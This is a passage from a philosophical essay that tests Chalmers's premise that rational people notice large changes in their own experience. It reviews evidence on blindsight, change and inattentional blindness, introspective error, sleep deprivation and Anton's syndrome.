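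Blindsight also fails to meet the condition that all other functions are intact. Phillips cites measurements showing that sensitivity to contrast in the blind field is about a hundred times lower than normal. Patients cannot recognize objects there, and rarely act on what appears there unless prompted. To match G.Y.'s scores on both sides, experimenters had to weaken the stimuli on his sighted side, and his reports and bets still differed between the two sides.

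The standard interpretation of blindsight, in which visual processing continues without experience, is the most useful one for a critic of Chalmers. On this interpretation, blindsight shows that some visual processing is not enough for experience, but Chalmers does not claim otherwise. His thesis covers only functional isomorphs, and a brain that has lost its primary visual cortex is not a functional isomorph of the brain it was before. The patient's reports also change.

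## Do healthy people notice large changes in what they see?

The patients described so far have damaged eyes or brains, so Chalmers can attribute their mistakes to lost function. He would find it harder to explain a large mistake by a healthy person who reasons well. Psychologists have found that healthy people regularly miss large changes in front of them, including the loss of most of the colour in a scene. These results count against the noticing premise only if the person's experience changed along with the scene, and researchers disagree about whether it did.

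### Changes during an interruption

Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change in a scene. In a common experiment, two nearly identical pictures alternate on a screen with a brief blank between them, and people look for the difference. *Chapter 5*, the attention chapter of a university textbook, reports that about 40 per cent of people fail to find even a large difference.

Without the blank between the two pictures, the difference would be easy to find, because a sudden change creates a flicker that draws attention to the right spot. The blank hides that flicker by making the whole screen flicker. Changing the picture during a blink or an eye movement also hides the change, as does adding a few small marks elsewhere at the same moment. Simons and Ambinder (2005) conclude that change blindness occurs whenever something diverts attention from the signal of the change. People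 are better at noticing changes to objects that stand out or are central to the meaning of the scene, presumably because they attend to those objects.

However, attending to an object isn't always enough to notice that it has changed. In *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (Simons and Levin, 1998), an experimenter asked a pedestrian for directions. While the pedestrian was answering, people carrying a door passed between them, and a different person took the experimenter's place behind it. About half of the pedestrians did not notice. Most people firmly believe that they would notice changes this large, so they overestimate how observant they are.

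But a pedestrian who misses the swap may be right about how the person in front of him looks now, and wrong only in thinking that it is the same person as before. To notice the swap, he would have had to remember the first person's appearance in enough detail and compare it with the second's. Joe, however, is wrong about his current experience of red, which he believes is bright. The pedestrians show that people often fail to detect a difference between an earlier experience and a later one, which can happen without their misjudging either.

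### Changes with no interruption

Joe's experience is supposed to fade in small steps, so experiments on slow change are closer to his case. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (2024), Frey, Koenig and colleagues showed people a 20-second video of a scene in which a large central area, such as a floor or a car, slowly changed colour over 16 seconds, for example from yellow to orange. Nothing interrupted the view. Participants knew that parts of the picture might change, and some smaller parts changed quickly to make this obvious.

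In one of the experiments, 417 people watched a video, answered a question about the colour of the changing area, and then described any changes they had noticed. Seven mentioned the slow change and seven gave ambiguous answers. The other 96.6 per cent missed it, even though the question had just drawn their attention to that area. *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (2024), the team's earlier work with similar videos, also reported that under 2 per cent of more than 1,000 people detected the change.

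The question about colour tested memory. When the video ended, the picture disappeared and participants heard a word naming the area. The picture then came back with the area in one of several colours, and participants said whether that colour was the same as just before the picture vanished. If the screen had been blank in between, they were more likely to accept the final colour than the initial one. If a busy cartoon had filled the screen, they accepted the two about equally often, but were less likely to accept a very different colour.

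Frey and colleagues conclude that people had two kinds of memory of the area. One was precise, but anything new on the screen erased it. The other lasted longer but was too coarse to distinguish yellow from orange. Comparing either memory with what they were seeing would not have revealed the change. The researchers predict that people would notice a slow change to a colour from the opposite side of the colour wheel, because the coarse memory can distinguish those colours. Nobody knows whether it could distinguish bright red from Joe's pale pink.

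A more recent study raises the possibility that the colour people experience changes less than the colour on the screen. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, showed people a cartoon couch that slowly changed hue, stopped the change at a random point, and asked them to pick its current hue from a colour wheel. People tended to pick a hue from earlier in the change. In the experiment where the couch was still visible when the question appeared, their choices moved only about 3.5 degrees around the wheel for every 10 degrees the couch's hue had moved. Of the 198 people in that experiment, 78.3 per cent said they had not noticed any change, although some of them had seen only a small one.

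Psychologists call this pull towards the recent past serial dependence. If it affects how the couch looks, people miss slow changes partly because their experience lags behind the scene, and they are less wrong about their experience than they seem. But the pull might affect only their judgement. In a further experiment, the couch turned into a boat of the same colour just as the question appeared. Serial dependence is weaker when the object changes, whereas a mere habit of answering would not be. Frey and Whitney report that the results support serial dependence. They also say it can arise at any stage of visual processing, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the pull changed how the couch looked or only how people judged it.

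### Taking the colour out of a scene

The experiments closest to Joe's condition remove colour from the parts of a scene that people aren't looking at directly. Cohen and Rubenstein (2020), in *How much color do we see in the blink of an eye?*, flashed a series of photographs and sometimes altered the last one, turning everything outside a small central patch grey or shifting the hues so that trees were blue. According to *how much color do we really see* (2020), a report on the study, 75 per cent of people missed the change when they were looking for faces in the centre, and 40 per cent missed it when they were judging whether the scene was indoors or outdoors.

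These people saw the altered picture only briefly. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) gave people much longer. The 160 participants wore virtual reality headsets that tracked their eyes. They spent 20 seconds at a time in filmed surroundings, such as a symphony rehearsal or a street dance, with no task except to look around as they would in real life.

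The first four scenes stayed in full colour. In the fifth, after seven seconds, colour began to fade everywhere except in a circle around where the person was looking. After five more seconds everything outside the circle was grey, and it stayed grey for the remaining eight. The circle moved with the person's eyes, so whatever they looked at directly was in colour. Within the circle, colour was full up to four degrees from the centre, then faded towards grey at the edge.

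The researchers used circles of four sizes, with 40 people for each size. The shares of the display in the table are estimates that treat the display as a flat rectangle of 90 by 100 degrees and assume the person is looking at the middle.

| Radius of the circle | Share of the display in grey | People who missed the change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | about 97% | 30% |
| 17.5 degrees | about 89% | 50% |
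| 25 degrees | about 78% | 65% |
| 32.5 degrees | about 63% | 83% |

A person counted as having missed the change only if they answered no to four increasingly specific questions. The last was "Did you notice anything different about the colors in the last scene?" They also had to confirm, after seeing what had happened, that they had not noticed it before.

Most people noticed when almost the whole display was grey, but 12 of the 40 people in that group did not. When the circle of colour was largest, most people did not notice that well over half of the display was grey.

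The experimenter then returned each person to the same scene, switched the surrounding colour off and on, and explained what had happened. Everyone could now see the grey, and they were astonished that they had missed it. Their eyes could therefore detect the difference. The outer retina has fewer colour-sensitive cells than the centre, but people see colour there almost as well if the coloured patches are large enough. The participants saw the grey this time because they were attending to the surroundings.

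People sometimes missed the loss of colour even when they were watching for it. In a second experiment, 20 people who had been through the first one pressed a button when they noticed the loss. They detected it about half the time when the circle that stayed in colour had a radius of 37.5 degrees. Cohen and colleagues point out that such a circle covers less than a third of what people see in everyday life. But the headset's picture ended about 45 degrees from the centre, so the grey that people missed was only a rim, and it was completely grey for just one second. This makes the second experiment much weaker evidence than the first that people can overlook a large loss.

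People would probably notice the loss more readily if they had a better idea of what the surroundings should look like, since noticing seems to depend on a comparison with what they expected. In a conference abstract by Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, people studied several scenes in virtual reality and later turned their heads towards a view that was grey outside a central circle. Two of the six who had just seen the neighbouring part of the scene noticed the missing colour, compared with none of the six who had seen a plain grey image. The abstract describes the difference as significant, but if two of the twelve were going to notice whatever they had just seen, both would fall in the same group nearly half the time.

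### Missed objects and cautious answers

All these experiments rely on people saying that they noticed nothing, and G.Y.'s answers showed how much such a report can depend on how cautious the person is. The same problem arises with inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes the classic experiments. In one, 79 per cent of people who were counting basketball passes in a video missed a woman with an umbrella who walked through the game. In a later version, the intruder was either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla costume, and 46 per cent missed it. According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a third of experienced police officers in a simulated traffic stop failed to notice a gun on the dashboard.

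In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who say they noticed nothing have no information about the object. Across five experiments with more than 25,000 people, they asked the usual question about noticing, then a forced-choice question about the object. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the last trial a red line flashed up at one side. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6 per cent said no. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said no, 63.6 per cent chose correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

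In another experiment, a brightly coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. Those who said they had noticed nothing did slightly better than chance when asked about its colour and shape, but not when asked which side it had been on. About 71 per cent of the people who were shown the shape said they had noticed it, and about 7 per cent of those who were shown a display without it said they had noticed one. The researchers calculated from these two figures that people were biased towards saying no.

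These results describe groups, so they don't show that everyone who denied noticing the red line had seen something. If about 27 per cent of those people had registered which side it was on and the rest had guessed, 63.6 per cent would have been right. Nartker's team also found that 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still did better than chance as a group. The team suspects that inattention reduces awareness without eliminating it, but accepts that the information might have been unconscious. Researchers also disagree about whether the information in blindsight is weakly conscious or unconscious.

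Nartker and colleagues also criticize the four yes-or-no questions that Cohen's team asked in series. Caution can affect the answers, and someone who has already said no may not want to take it back. Cohen's team had no comparison group whose last scene stayed in colour, so nobody can calculate how cautious their participants were. Some of those who missed the change may have had a vague impression that the scene looked dull and not mentioned it. But their astonishment when they saw the grey suggests that few had suspected anything so drastic.

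### The rich view and the sparse view

Even if people sincerely believed that the colours hadn't changed, they weren't necessarily wrong about their experience. The scene changed, but whether their experience changed depends on how much of the scene they had been experiencing.

According to the rich view, people experience far more than they can attend to, remember or report. Block defends this view in *Perceptual Consciousness Overflows Cognitive Access* (2011). According to the sparse view, people experience little beyond what they attend to, and their impression of a detailed and colourful scene is largely mistaken.

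Twelve people missed the change when only the smallest circle was in colour. On the rich view, their experience was colourful right out to the edges for the first seven seconds, and then most of it turned grey. If so, these healthy people didn't notice a drastic change in their experience, either because they forgot it at once or because that part of their experience never became available for attention and memory.

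On the sparse view, she experienced little colour away from the point where she was looking, even at the start. Removing the colour there barely changed her experience, so she missed a change in the scene but was right that her experience was much as before. If she also believed that she was experiencing colour across her whole visual field, that belief was already false before the researchers altered anything. Such an overestimate of her own experience is, in one respect, closer to Joe's mistake than a failure to notice a change is.

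However, she may not have had any such belief. When people say that everything around them looks colourful, they may mean that they find colour wherever they look. This was true of her throughout the experiment, because the coloured circle followed her eyes. Another possibility is that her brain filled in the missing colour, in which case she made no mistake. Cohen and colleagues mention this explanation but say it would be hard to test, since researchers can't easily distinguish someone who knows that a tree is green from someone who experiences it as green.

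Cohen and colleagues lean towards the sparse view. They concede that it may be logically impossible to rule out forgetting or unavailability in an experiment that questions people afterwards. But they would find it surprising if someone saw the colour vanish from over 95 per cent of their visual world and immediately forgot. They also say that earlier experiments, designed to tell a failure to see from a failure to remember, consistently supported a failure to see. These are good reasons to doubt that people forgot the grey, but weaker reasons to deny that they experienced it, because on Block's version of the rich view the experience might never have reached memory.

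Modelling human sight doesn't settle the question either. Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, built a detailed model and applied it to photographs of natural scenes. In the model, there was no large qualitative difference between the centre and the edges in how colourful or sharp the scenes were. This helps the rich view by showing that the signals could support a colourful experience, but it doesn't show which signals people experience.

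Some researchers think people overrate what they see at the edges of their vision, an effect known as inflation. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, a review, describes experiments in which people were more willing to say they had detected something at the edge of their vision than at the centre, even when they could detect it equally well in both places. *Underconfidence in peripheral vision* reports the reverse, that people underrate what they see at the edges. The people in that study were attending to the edges, and the paper suggests inflation could mainly affect places people are not attending to.

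People can't check whether they experience colour at the edge of their sight when they aren't attending to it, because checking means attending to it. On both views people experience colour there when they attend to it, so finding it doesn't show whether they experienced it a moment earlier.

### Attention and the four conditions

The people in the virtual reality experiment meet the condition of sound reasoning better than any group of patients, because they were young adults with no neurological or psychiatric conditions and they accepted the truth as soon as they saw it. Change blindness is therefore an attractive example for critics of Chalmers, and Schwitzgebel has used it in this way.

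Whether the participants meet the condition that experience is reduced depends on which view is right. On the rich view, they lost a great deal of colour from their experience, and on the sparse view, they had little to lose. As for the condition that beliefs and reports deny the loss, they did say they had noticed nothing different about the colours, but this is a weaker claim than Joe's that the uniforms look bright.

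Chalmers could also attribute their mistake to distraction, which is one of the exceptions he allows, although it was an unusual kind of distraction because they had nothing to do but look around. People attend to only a small part of what is in front of them at any moment, so if inattention excuses a mistake about experience, the noticing premise applies only to the part of experience that a person is attending to. This restriction would weaken the premise greatly on the rich view, where most experience lies outside attention, but very little on the sparse view.

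Even the narrower premise would cover Joe, who is attending to the players. The participants in virtual reality saw the grey as soon as they attended to it, because their brains were working normally and the light reaching their eyes had changed. *Color needs luminance for visual selection during scene search* notes that a lack of colour at the edges of a scene affects search times and eye movements, so the change can influence behaviour even when people are not looking for it. Joe's signals have not changed, so attending to the uniforms gives him nothing new to notice.

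## How reliable are people's judgements about their own experience?

The mistakes described so far mostly involve damaged eyes or brains, or inattention. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that healthy people also misjudge their experience very often, even when they are calm, attentive and doing their best to describe it. He thinks people need introspection but mostly do it badly, making "gross, enduring mistakes" about basic features of their current experience. If he is right, the regularity that Chalmers relies on is weaker than it seems, and Joe is less unusual.

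### Explaining a choice and describing an experience

Psychologists have long known that people are poor at explaining their own choices. Schwitzgebel mentions someone who doesn't know why they picked a particular pair of socks, an example he takes from a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. That person may still know how the socks look to them and whether their back hurts. To find out what caused the choice, they would have to compare many choices made under different conditions, because attending closely to one experience isn't enough.

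In *The empirical case against introspection*, Peels (2016) reviews five arguments that use experiments to discredit introspection, and concludes that people can go on treating introspection of their experience as an important source of knowledge. In his view, the experiments either don't concern introspection or fail to show that it is unreliable.

Chalmers's premise is about what people's experiences are like, whatever caused them, and so are Schwitzgebel's main examples, which concern sight, emotion and thought.

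### How much of the view is clear?

Schwitzgebel asks people how much of the scene in front of them they experience clearly at any one moment. Most say a fairly wide area, perhaps a square foot of their desk or 30 degrees of the visual field. He recommends a demonstration that the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested in 1991. A person takes a card from a pack without looking at it, holds it at arm's length just outside the field of view, and slowly moves it towards a point straight ahead while keeping both eyes fixed on that point. Most people are surprised at how close the card has to come before they can tell its colour, suit and value. They may be unable to tell a jack from a queen when the card is almost at the centre of their view, because the eye picks up shape and colour precisely only in a central area one or two degrees wide, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length.

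The card exercise alone shows only that people overrate what they can make out. Schwitzgebel accepts that their experience might still be sharp over a wide area, because the brain could use its knowledge of the scene to add detail that the eyes don't supply. So he suggests a second exercise, in which people let their eyes wander over a book cover while thinking about how the parts they are *not* looking at appear. Most people who try this say they were wrong before, and conclude that only a tiny area is clear at any moment and that it shifts rapidly around an indistinct background.

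He thinks the original mistake comes from the way people check. When they wonder whether the stapler is clear, they look at it, and it is. They do the same with the pen, and conclude that both were clear all along. This is like believing that a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever one opens the door. Someone who believes that a circle 30 degrees wide is clear, when only two degrees are, has overestimated the width of the clear region by a factor of 15 and its area by a factor of about 225.

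Schwitzgebel's evidence is informal. It comes from conversations with people he had coached, and he hopes he did not browbeat them. But his argument holds even if their second opinion is wrong. If experience really is sharp over a wide area, then sincere and patient introspection led the people who changed their minds to a false view.

A defender of introspection could say that both opinions were right, because attending to one's experience in a new way changes it. Schwitzgebel finds this reply awkward. It implies that people are accurate about their experience at each moment but have no idea how much it has changed in the last few minutes, since they believe it was the same all along.

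The more effective reply, in Bayne's *Introspective Insecurity*, distinguishes direct judgements about a present experience, such as "This card looks blurred to me", from general beliefs built up over time, such as "A wide area of my visual field is always clear". People who try the card demonstration get the general belief wrong, but they don't claim to experience the off-centre card in sharp detail. They correct the general belief by relying on direct judgements, so the demonstration works only if direct judgements are trustworthy.

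### Anger over the dishes

Schwitzgebel takes a different kind of example from emotion, asking whether joy always feels the same, whether emotional experience is just the experience of one's body, and whether it has a location. He expects most readers to be unsure even while they are feeling an emotion, though they could easily answer equally basic questions about a car, such as how many wheels it has.

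He also describes being wrong about his own anger. When his wife tells him that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again, he reflects sincerely, finds no anger, and says so. He thinks she is usually right, though, because she reads his face better than he introspects. He admits that his self-image gets in the way, but says that it usually does when people judge their own emotions.

Schwitzgebel's example works only if he *felt* angry. If he was only acting angrily, or was about to become angry, he could have been right that he felt no anger. He thinks it implausible that all mistakes about emotion can be explained this way, which seems fair. But his wife was judging from his face, which is weak evidence of whether he already felt angry.

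Bayne offers another explanation of people's uncertainty. He argues that a person can tell an experience apart from their others without being able to say what type it is, much as someone can pick out a bird in the sky without recognizing it as a bird. The experiences that go with boredom, anxiety and irritation may overlap and mix, so someone who can't say which of the three they are feeling may be aware of the experience but lack a word that fits it. On this account, they can't classify the experience but still have some idea what it is like.

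### A vote on what thinking is like

In 2002, Chalmers and David Hoy ran a summer seminar in Santa Cruz for professional philosophers of mind. For a week the participants discussed whether thinking has an experience of its own, beyond the mental pictures, silent words and feelings that accompany it. At the end, 17 of them said it does and eight said it doesn't. Schwitzgebel recalls that he and one other participant said they didn't know.

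If thinking is broadly alike for everyone, at least eight of these 25 people were wrong about something they had been doing all week. Either some had failed to notice an experience they had constantly, or others had reported one they did not have. Schwitzgebel points out that the participants, by contrast, easily agreed that there was a table in the room.

Bayne doubts that thinking is simply different for different people, because differences that deep should show up in how people think and behave, and there is no sign that they do. He takes more seriously the possibility that the two sides mean different things by "experience", with one side using the word only for something like sensation. *Cognitive Phenomenology*, a blog post about the dispute, argues that introspection inspires confidence mainly about simple claims, such as what a particular experience is like now, whereas the philosophers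 disagree about whether one kind of experience could be explained by another, which is a complicated generalization.

Schwitzgebel asks readers to think of the Prince of Wales, set aside any image or inner words, and check whether any experience is left. To him, this doesn't feel like a question about what words mean. But he can't rule out that people who give different answers are applying different standards to the same experience. Phillips suspects that the blindsight patient G.Y. is doing this when he says that he sees nothing.

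### Easy cases as well as hard ones

Schwitzgebel generalizes from these examples to the claim that introspection is "faulty, untrustworthy, and misleading". He grants that it is hard to go wrong about a vivid pain, or about the colour of a bright red object viewed directly in good light, but he thinks that judging introspection only by those two examples "rigs the game".

Bayne, in work with the philosopher Maja Spener, replies that judging introspection only by difficult examples is as biased as judging it only by easy ones. They argue that introspection is reliable in some areas and unreliable in others, and that one needs to know what makes a question hard before concluding anything about the easy ones. Uncertainty about whether joy has a location is no reason to doubt someone who says that they are in severe pain or that a tomato looks bright red to them. Spener writes in *Calibrating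 Introspection* that nobody can credibly reject introspection wholesale, although she agrees that philosophers and psychologists have trusted it too much.

Schwitzgebel replies that pain is not always so simple. People confuse mild pains with itches, and a football player may sincerely deny that he is hurt. These cases are less clear than the ones he has conceded, and the player may really feel no pain while absorbed in the game. Schwitzgebel also argues, in his 2013 *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener*, that introspection could be minimally reliable and still be massively wrong on most questions that matter to a science of consciousness. Irvine (2019), in *Developing Dark Pessimism Towards the Justificatory Role of Introspective Reports*, likewise argues that introspective reports cannot settle the long-standing debates in that science. But someone can accept all this and still think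 Joe would know whether he was experiencing bright red.

In *Introspection and Intuition*, Bayne suggests one reason why some judgements about experience are easier than others. Someone who judges that they are experiencing a red light is usually also ready to judge that there is a red light in front of them. Bayne calls the first judgement "scaffolded" because the second supports it. The judgement that one is merely *imagining* a red light is "freestanding", since no judgement about the world goes with it. People can calibrate scaffolded judgements against what they know of their surroundings, so these ought to be more secure. This would explain why questions about mental imagery are so hard, and Bayne allows that people may well be wrong about how rich their mental pictures are. Pain fits less neatly, because a headache need not correspond to anything outside the person's head.

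### Do tired people know that they are tired?

Chalmers remarked that drowsy people do not believe they are wide awake. Sleep researchers have collected a good deal of evidence relevant to this claim, though for other purposes.

Researchers usually measure sleepiness by asking people to pick a number. The Stanford Sleepiness Scale runs from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (about to fall asleep), and the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and struggling to stay awake). *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, a review, describes as well replicated the finding that people rate themselves as progressively sleepier the longer they stay awake. Medical residents also report more sleepiness after a night shift. These findings support Chalmers's remark.

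People who sleep too little for many nights in a row seem to judge their own impairment less well. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) found that healthy adults who slept six hours or less a night for two weeks did as badly on some tests as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Their ratings suggested that they were largely unaware of how much worse they were doing. According to soon.works' summary of the study, *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, 14 nights of four or six hours raised people's ratings on the Stanford Sleepiness Scale by about one point, while three days without sleep raised them by more than two.

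The four-hour group performed worse than the six-hour group, but the researchers found no significant difference in how fast the two groups' sleepiness ratings rose (P = 0.75 on the Stanford scale and 0.22 on the Karolinska scale). The study may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

These figures suggest that people slightly underrated their tiredness. During total sleep deprivation the ratings rose in nearly a straight line, so two nights without sleep should have added roughly 1.4 points. If the short sleepers were as impaired as people who had missed two nights of sleep, they rated themselves about half a point too low on a seven-point scale. This estimate assumes that feeling sleepy and performing badly normally increase together, which is part of what is in doubt.

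Ratings may also level off. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young healthy men rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale, where 3 means "alert" and 5 means "neither alert nor sleepy". Their average rating was 3.22 before researchers restricted their sleep, 3.82 on the first day of restriction, 4.66 on the fourth and 4.73 on the seventh, then fell to 2.85 after three days of recovery. So after a week of restricted sleep, they still rated themselves, on average, as slightly more alert than neutral. The rise came mostly from morning ratings, which had reached 5.38 by the fourth day. Evening ratings did not rise significantly.

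Performance can keep getting worse for longer. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* reports results from a test in which people press a button as soon as a signal appears, and a response that comes too late counts as a lapse. Among people sleeping five hours a night, lapses increased at a rate of 1.78 in the first week and 4.75 in the second. At six and a half hours, the rates were 1.77 and 1.90. Someone whose ratings had levelled off after a few days would therefore become steadily worse at judging their own state, but this inference combines results from different people in different studies.

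Milder sleep loss seems to leave people able to judge their own performance. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, participants did worse on a test of attention after sleeping less than usual. They correctly reported doing worse, and said they had tried harder.

The button test measures how quickly people respond and the rating measures how sleepy they say they feel, but neither measures how rich or vivid their experience is. A person who has slept badly for a fortnight may respond slowly and still experience colours as vividly as ever. If they say they feel only a little sleepy, they may be right about the feeling and wrong only about how well they can drive. These results therefore show that people misjudge their abilities, but give little reason to think they misjudge their experience. On average, participants also kept saying they were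 sleepier than usual, which is roughly what Chalmers would expect.

### Falling asleep and running short of oxygen

Chalmers was thinking of someone who is falling asleep, and whose experience is presumably becoming fainter. Researchers identify the start of sleep from changes in brain waves, and people woken soon afterwards sometimes insist that they had been awake. They would contradict Chalmers only if they had believed, while their experience was fading, that it was as full as ever. Reports made after waking can't establish that. These people may have forgotten what the last minute was like, or they may have been following a drifting train of thought and called that being awake. In the second case, they would be wrong about whether they were asleep but right about their experience.

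Chalmers makes an exception for people who start to dream, because he thinks they very likely have intense experiences. Schwitzgebel is less sure. Dreamers accept absurdities, such as that a seal is their sister, and he suggests that they may likewise judge that something is red without experiencing red. If so, dreamers would be badly wrong about their experience every night. But dreamers don't reason soundly, so Chalmers could treat them as he treats patients who deny their blindness.

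Lack of oxygen at high altitude can also impair people's thinking before they realize that anything is wrong. Pilots practise in low-oxygen chambers partly to learn their own early symptoms, because at 25,000 feet someone without extra oxygen has only a few minutes to act sensibly. A pilot who gets simple sums wrong and says he feels fine has misjudged his abilities, but it is less clear that he has misjudged his experience. Low oxygen can make people cheerful, so he may be right that he feels fine. He also fails the condition of sound reasoning, because the lack of oxygen has impaired his reasoning along with his arithmetic.

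### Gaps that nobody registers

Some philosophers and scientists have wondered whether experience is continuous. Suppose a person's experience occasionally stopped for a fraction of a second. They could not notice the gap while it lasted. Afterwards they would remember what came before and after it but no blank in between, so their experience would seem to have been continuous.

People hardly ever notice the world going dark when they blink, so they can overlook a gap in visual input, but the brain may keep the experience going across it. During some epileptic seizures, a person stops responding for several seconds and then carries on, often unaware that anything has happened. It is more plausible that experience stops in these cases, but the person's behaviour also stops, and onlookers can see that.

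Gaps that left no trace in behaviour or memory would be very hard to detect, so the hypothesis remains speculative. Even if it is true, the person is mistaken only later, about the past. During the gap they experience nothing and believe nothing about their experience, which is like the total loss that Chalmers says would leave nobody to be wrong. Joe, by contrast, is awake and watching the game, and he is wrong about what he is experiencing as he speaks.

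### How these errors compare with Joe's

Some of the errors Schwitzgebel describes are as large as Joe's. Someone who thinks their clear vision covers a square foot, when it covers a thumbnail's width, is at least as wrong as someone who mistakes pale pink for bright red. If the noticing premise were that rational people make no big mistakes about their experience, this example would refute it.

Joe, however, is wrong about the bright colours he is looking at and about a throbbing headache, which are almost exactly the two examples that Schwitzgebel concedes are hard to get wrong. The errors in healthy people mostly concern the parts of a scene they are not looking at, the classification of a mood, or a general theory of what thinking is like. None of them involves a healthy person staring at a red shirt and being mistaken about whether it looks bright.

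People can also correct many of these errors. A few minutes spent looking at a book cover is enough to change most people's minds about how much they see clearly. Such an exercise would not help Joe, because his beliefs about his experience cannot change.

But judgements in the easy cases may be less reliable than they seem. Schwitzgebel thinks that people are confident about their experience partly because "no one ever scolds us for getting it wrong". He also suspects that people often infer their experience from what they know about the object. Someone who knows that a tomato is evenly red may infer that they are having an experience of even redness. This inference would normally be right in healthy people, but it would mislead Joe, since he can still tell that the uniforms are bright red, and this would support his belief that he is experiencing them that way.

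The same difficulty affects Bayne's suggestion that people's judgements about their experience deserve trust when those judgements agree with what they can detect in the world. Joe's judgements agree perfectly with his abilities, so by that test he would be as trustworthy as anyone else at the game.

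## Must a rational subject know what it is experiencing?

Chalmers treats people's reliability about their own experience as a regularity that happens to hold in the actual world. Some philosophers think a rational being could not have an experience without being in a position to know about it. If they are right, we can rule out Joe's condition without clinical evidence. Others think introspection is a brain mechanism that can break down like any other. The support for the noticing premise therefore depends on what it is to know one's own experience.

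### Self-blindness

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker defended the tighter connection in the 1980s and 1990s. He argued that there could be no "self-blind" creature, meaning one that is rational and has concepts such as pain and belief, but can learn about its own mental states only as an outsider would, by watching how it behaves. A rational person with a headache takes an aspirin to get rid of the pain, so they must be aware of the pain, or they would have no reason to take one. He argued similarly about belief. A rational person who believes that it is raining can see that it would be absurd to say "It is raining but I don't believe it". They will therefore be ready to say that they believe it, just as a self-aware person would, and it is hard to see what their supposed blindness amounts to.

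A self-blind person has an experience and can't tell that they have it. Joe is self-blind to his pale pink experience, but he also makes the opposite mistake of believing he has a bright red one.

Shoemaker's argument has less force against Joe than one might expect. Shoemaker infers that a person is aware of a pain from behaviour that makes sense only if they are aware of it. Joe takes an aspirin too, which would make sense if he had a throbbing headache, but he feels only a twinge. Shoemaker could answer that any state that makes a rational person groan and reach for the aspirin is a bad headache, so Joe has one. A critic who thinks biochemistry matters will not accept this, because it assumes that what a pain does determines how it feels.

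### Imitation pain

In 1975 Shoemaker had given a different argument, about believing in an experience that one lacks. Macpherson explains it with a simplified account of pain, in which bodily damage causes a pain that makes the person cry out, run away and judge that they are in a state that feels nasty. That judgement leads them to say "I'm in pain". Shoemaker considered an "ersatz" pain, which has the same causes and effects but no feeling, so that someone who had one would be just as convinced that it hurt. He asked how any of us could then justify denying that our own pains are ersatz. Since people clearly can know that they have feelings, he concluded that ersatz pains are logically impossible.

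The argument can be adapted to Joe. If bright red could fade to pink while a person's judgements stayed the same, nobody could be sure that their own colours hadn't faded. But the possibility of error doesn't always rule out knowledge. People know there is a table in front of them even though someone could hallucinate one. Macpherson accepts this, but she thinks philosophers have to explain why. She is dissatisfied with the usual explanation, that people know things when their methods are in fact reliable. In her view, a person's knowledge that they are having experiences doesn't depend on any such outside condition.

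Shoemaker's conclusion is stronger than Chalmers needs or accepts. Chalmers grants that a functional isomorph without experience is logically possible and denies only that the laws of nature allow one.

### Anton's syndrome as a counterexample

Macpherson thinks Anton's syndrome, in which blind patients say they can see, gives a reason to doubt Shoemaker's argument. In her view, these patients have no visual experience and confabulate when they claim to have it. They don't have ersatz experiences, because they have lost the abilities that go with sight. But they seem to judge that they are having an experience when they are not, which is the kind of error that made ersatz pains worrying.

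She gives three reasons against the rival suggestion that the patients have mental images and mistake them for sight. First, blind people who have such images, as in Charles Bonnet syndrome, don't usually think that they can see. In one study, 82 per cent of people with the syndrome always knew immediately that their hallucinations were unreal, although these could be clearer than normal sight. Patients with Anton's syndrome often describe what they say they see as vague or blurry, so vividness can't explain why they are fooled when people with Charles Bonnet syndrome usually aren't. Second, H.S. claimed to see her doctor's face but was unsure whether he was wearing glasses. Third, H.S.'s descriptions followed whatever she had just heard or been asked. If she was describing images, they must have changed with every remark, which a normal person would find disturbing.

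The third reason is the weakest. Macpherson expects a patient to notice and report something strange about her experience, but also holds that the same patient can't tell she has no visual experience at all. A patient who misjudges her experience that badly might not be disturbed by it either.

Shoemaker can simply reply that these patients aren't rational. Macpherson grants that they are not completely reasonable, and psychiatrists class the syndrome as a delusion, a false belief held firmly despite obvious proof against it. Chalmers answers the same objection by saying that "anything goes" once a person's ways of forming beliefs are impaired, since they might believe that they are Napoleon.

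This answer protects the argument about self-blindness, which covers only rational creatures. It protects the 1975 argument less well. If an irrational person can be convinced that they are seeing when they experience nothing, conviction alone doesn't show anyone that they have experiences. They also need to know that they are rational, and a deluded person may be equally sure of that. Shoemaker's sceptical question would then become a question about one's own sanity. Mogensen adds that Chalmers must explain why it is much harder to accept that Joe could be blind without noticing than to accept Anton's syndrome, which really occurs.

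### Detecting an experience or containing it

Detection views hold that an experience and the belief about it are separate states, and that introspection is the process by which the experience produces the belief. That process can fail even in someone who reasons well, just as a sensible driver can run out of petrol because the fuel gauge is stuck. On these views, the noticing premise is a claim about how reliable introspection is.

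Some theories of the brain suggest that introspection is imperfect even in healthy people. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that activity confined to visual areas at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. As Mogensen points out, such activity need not be available for a person to report, so a healthy person could have an experience without introspective access to it.

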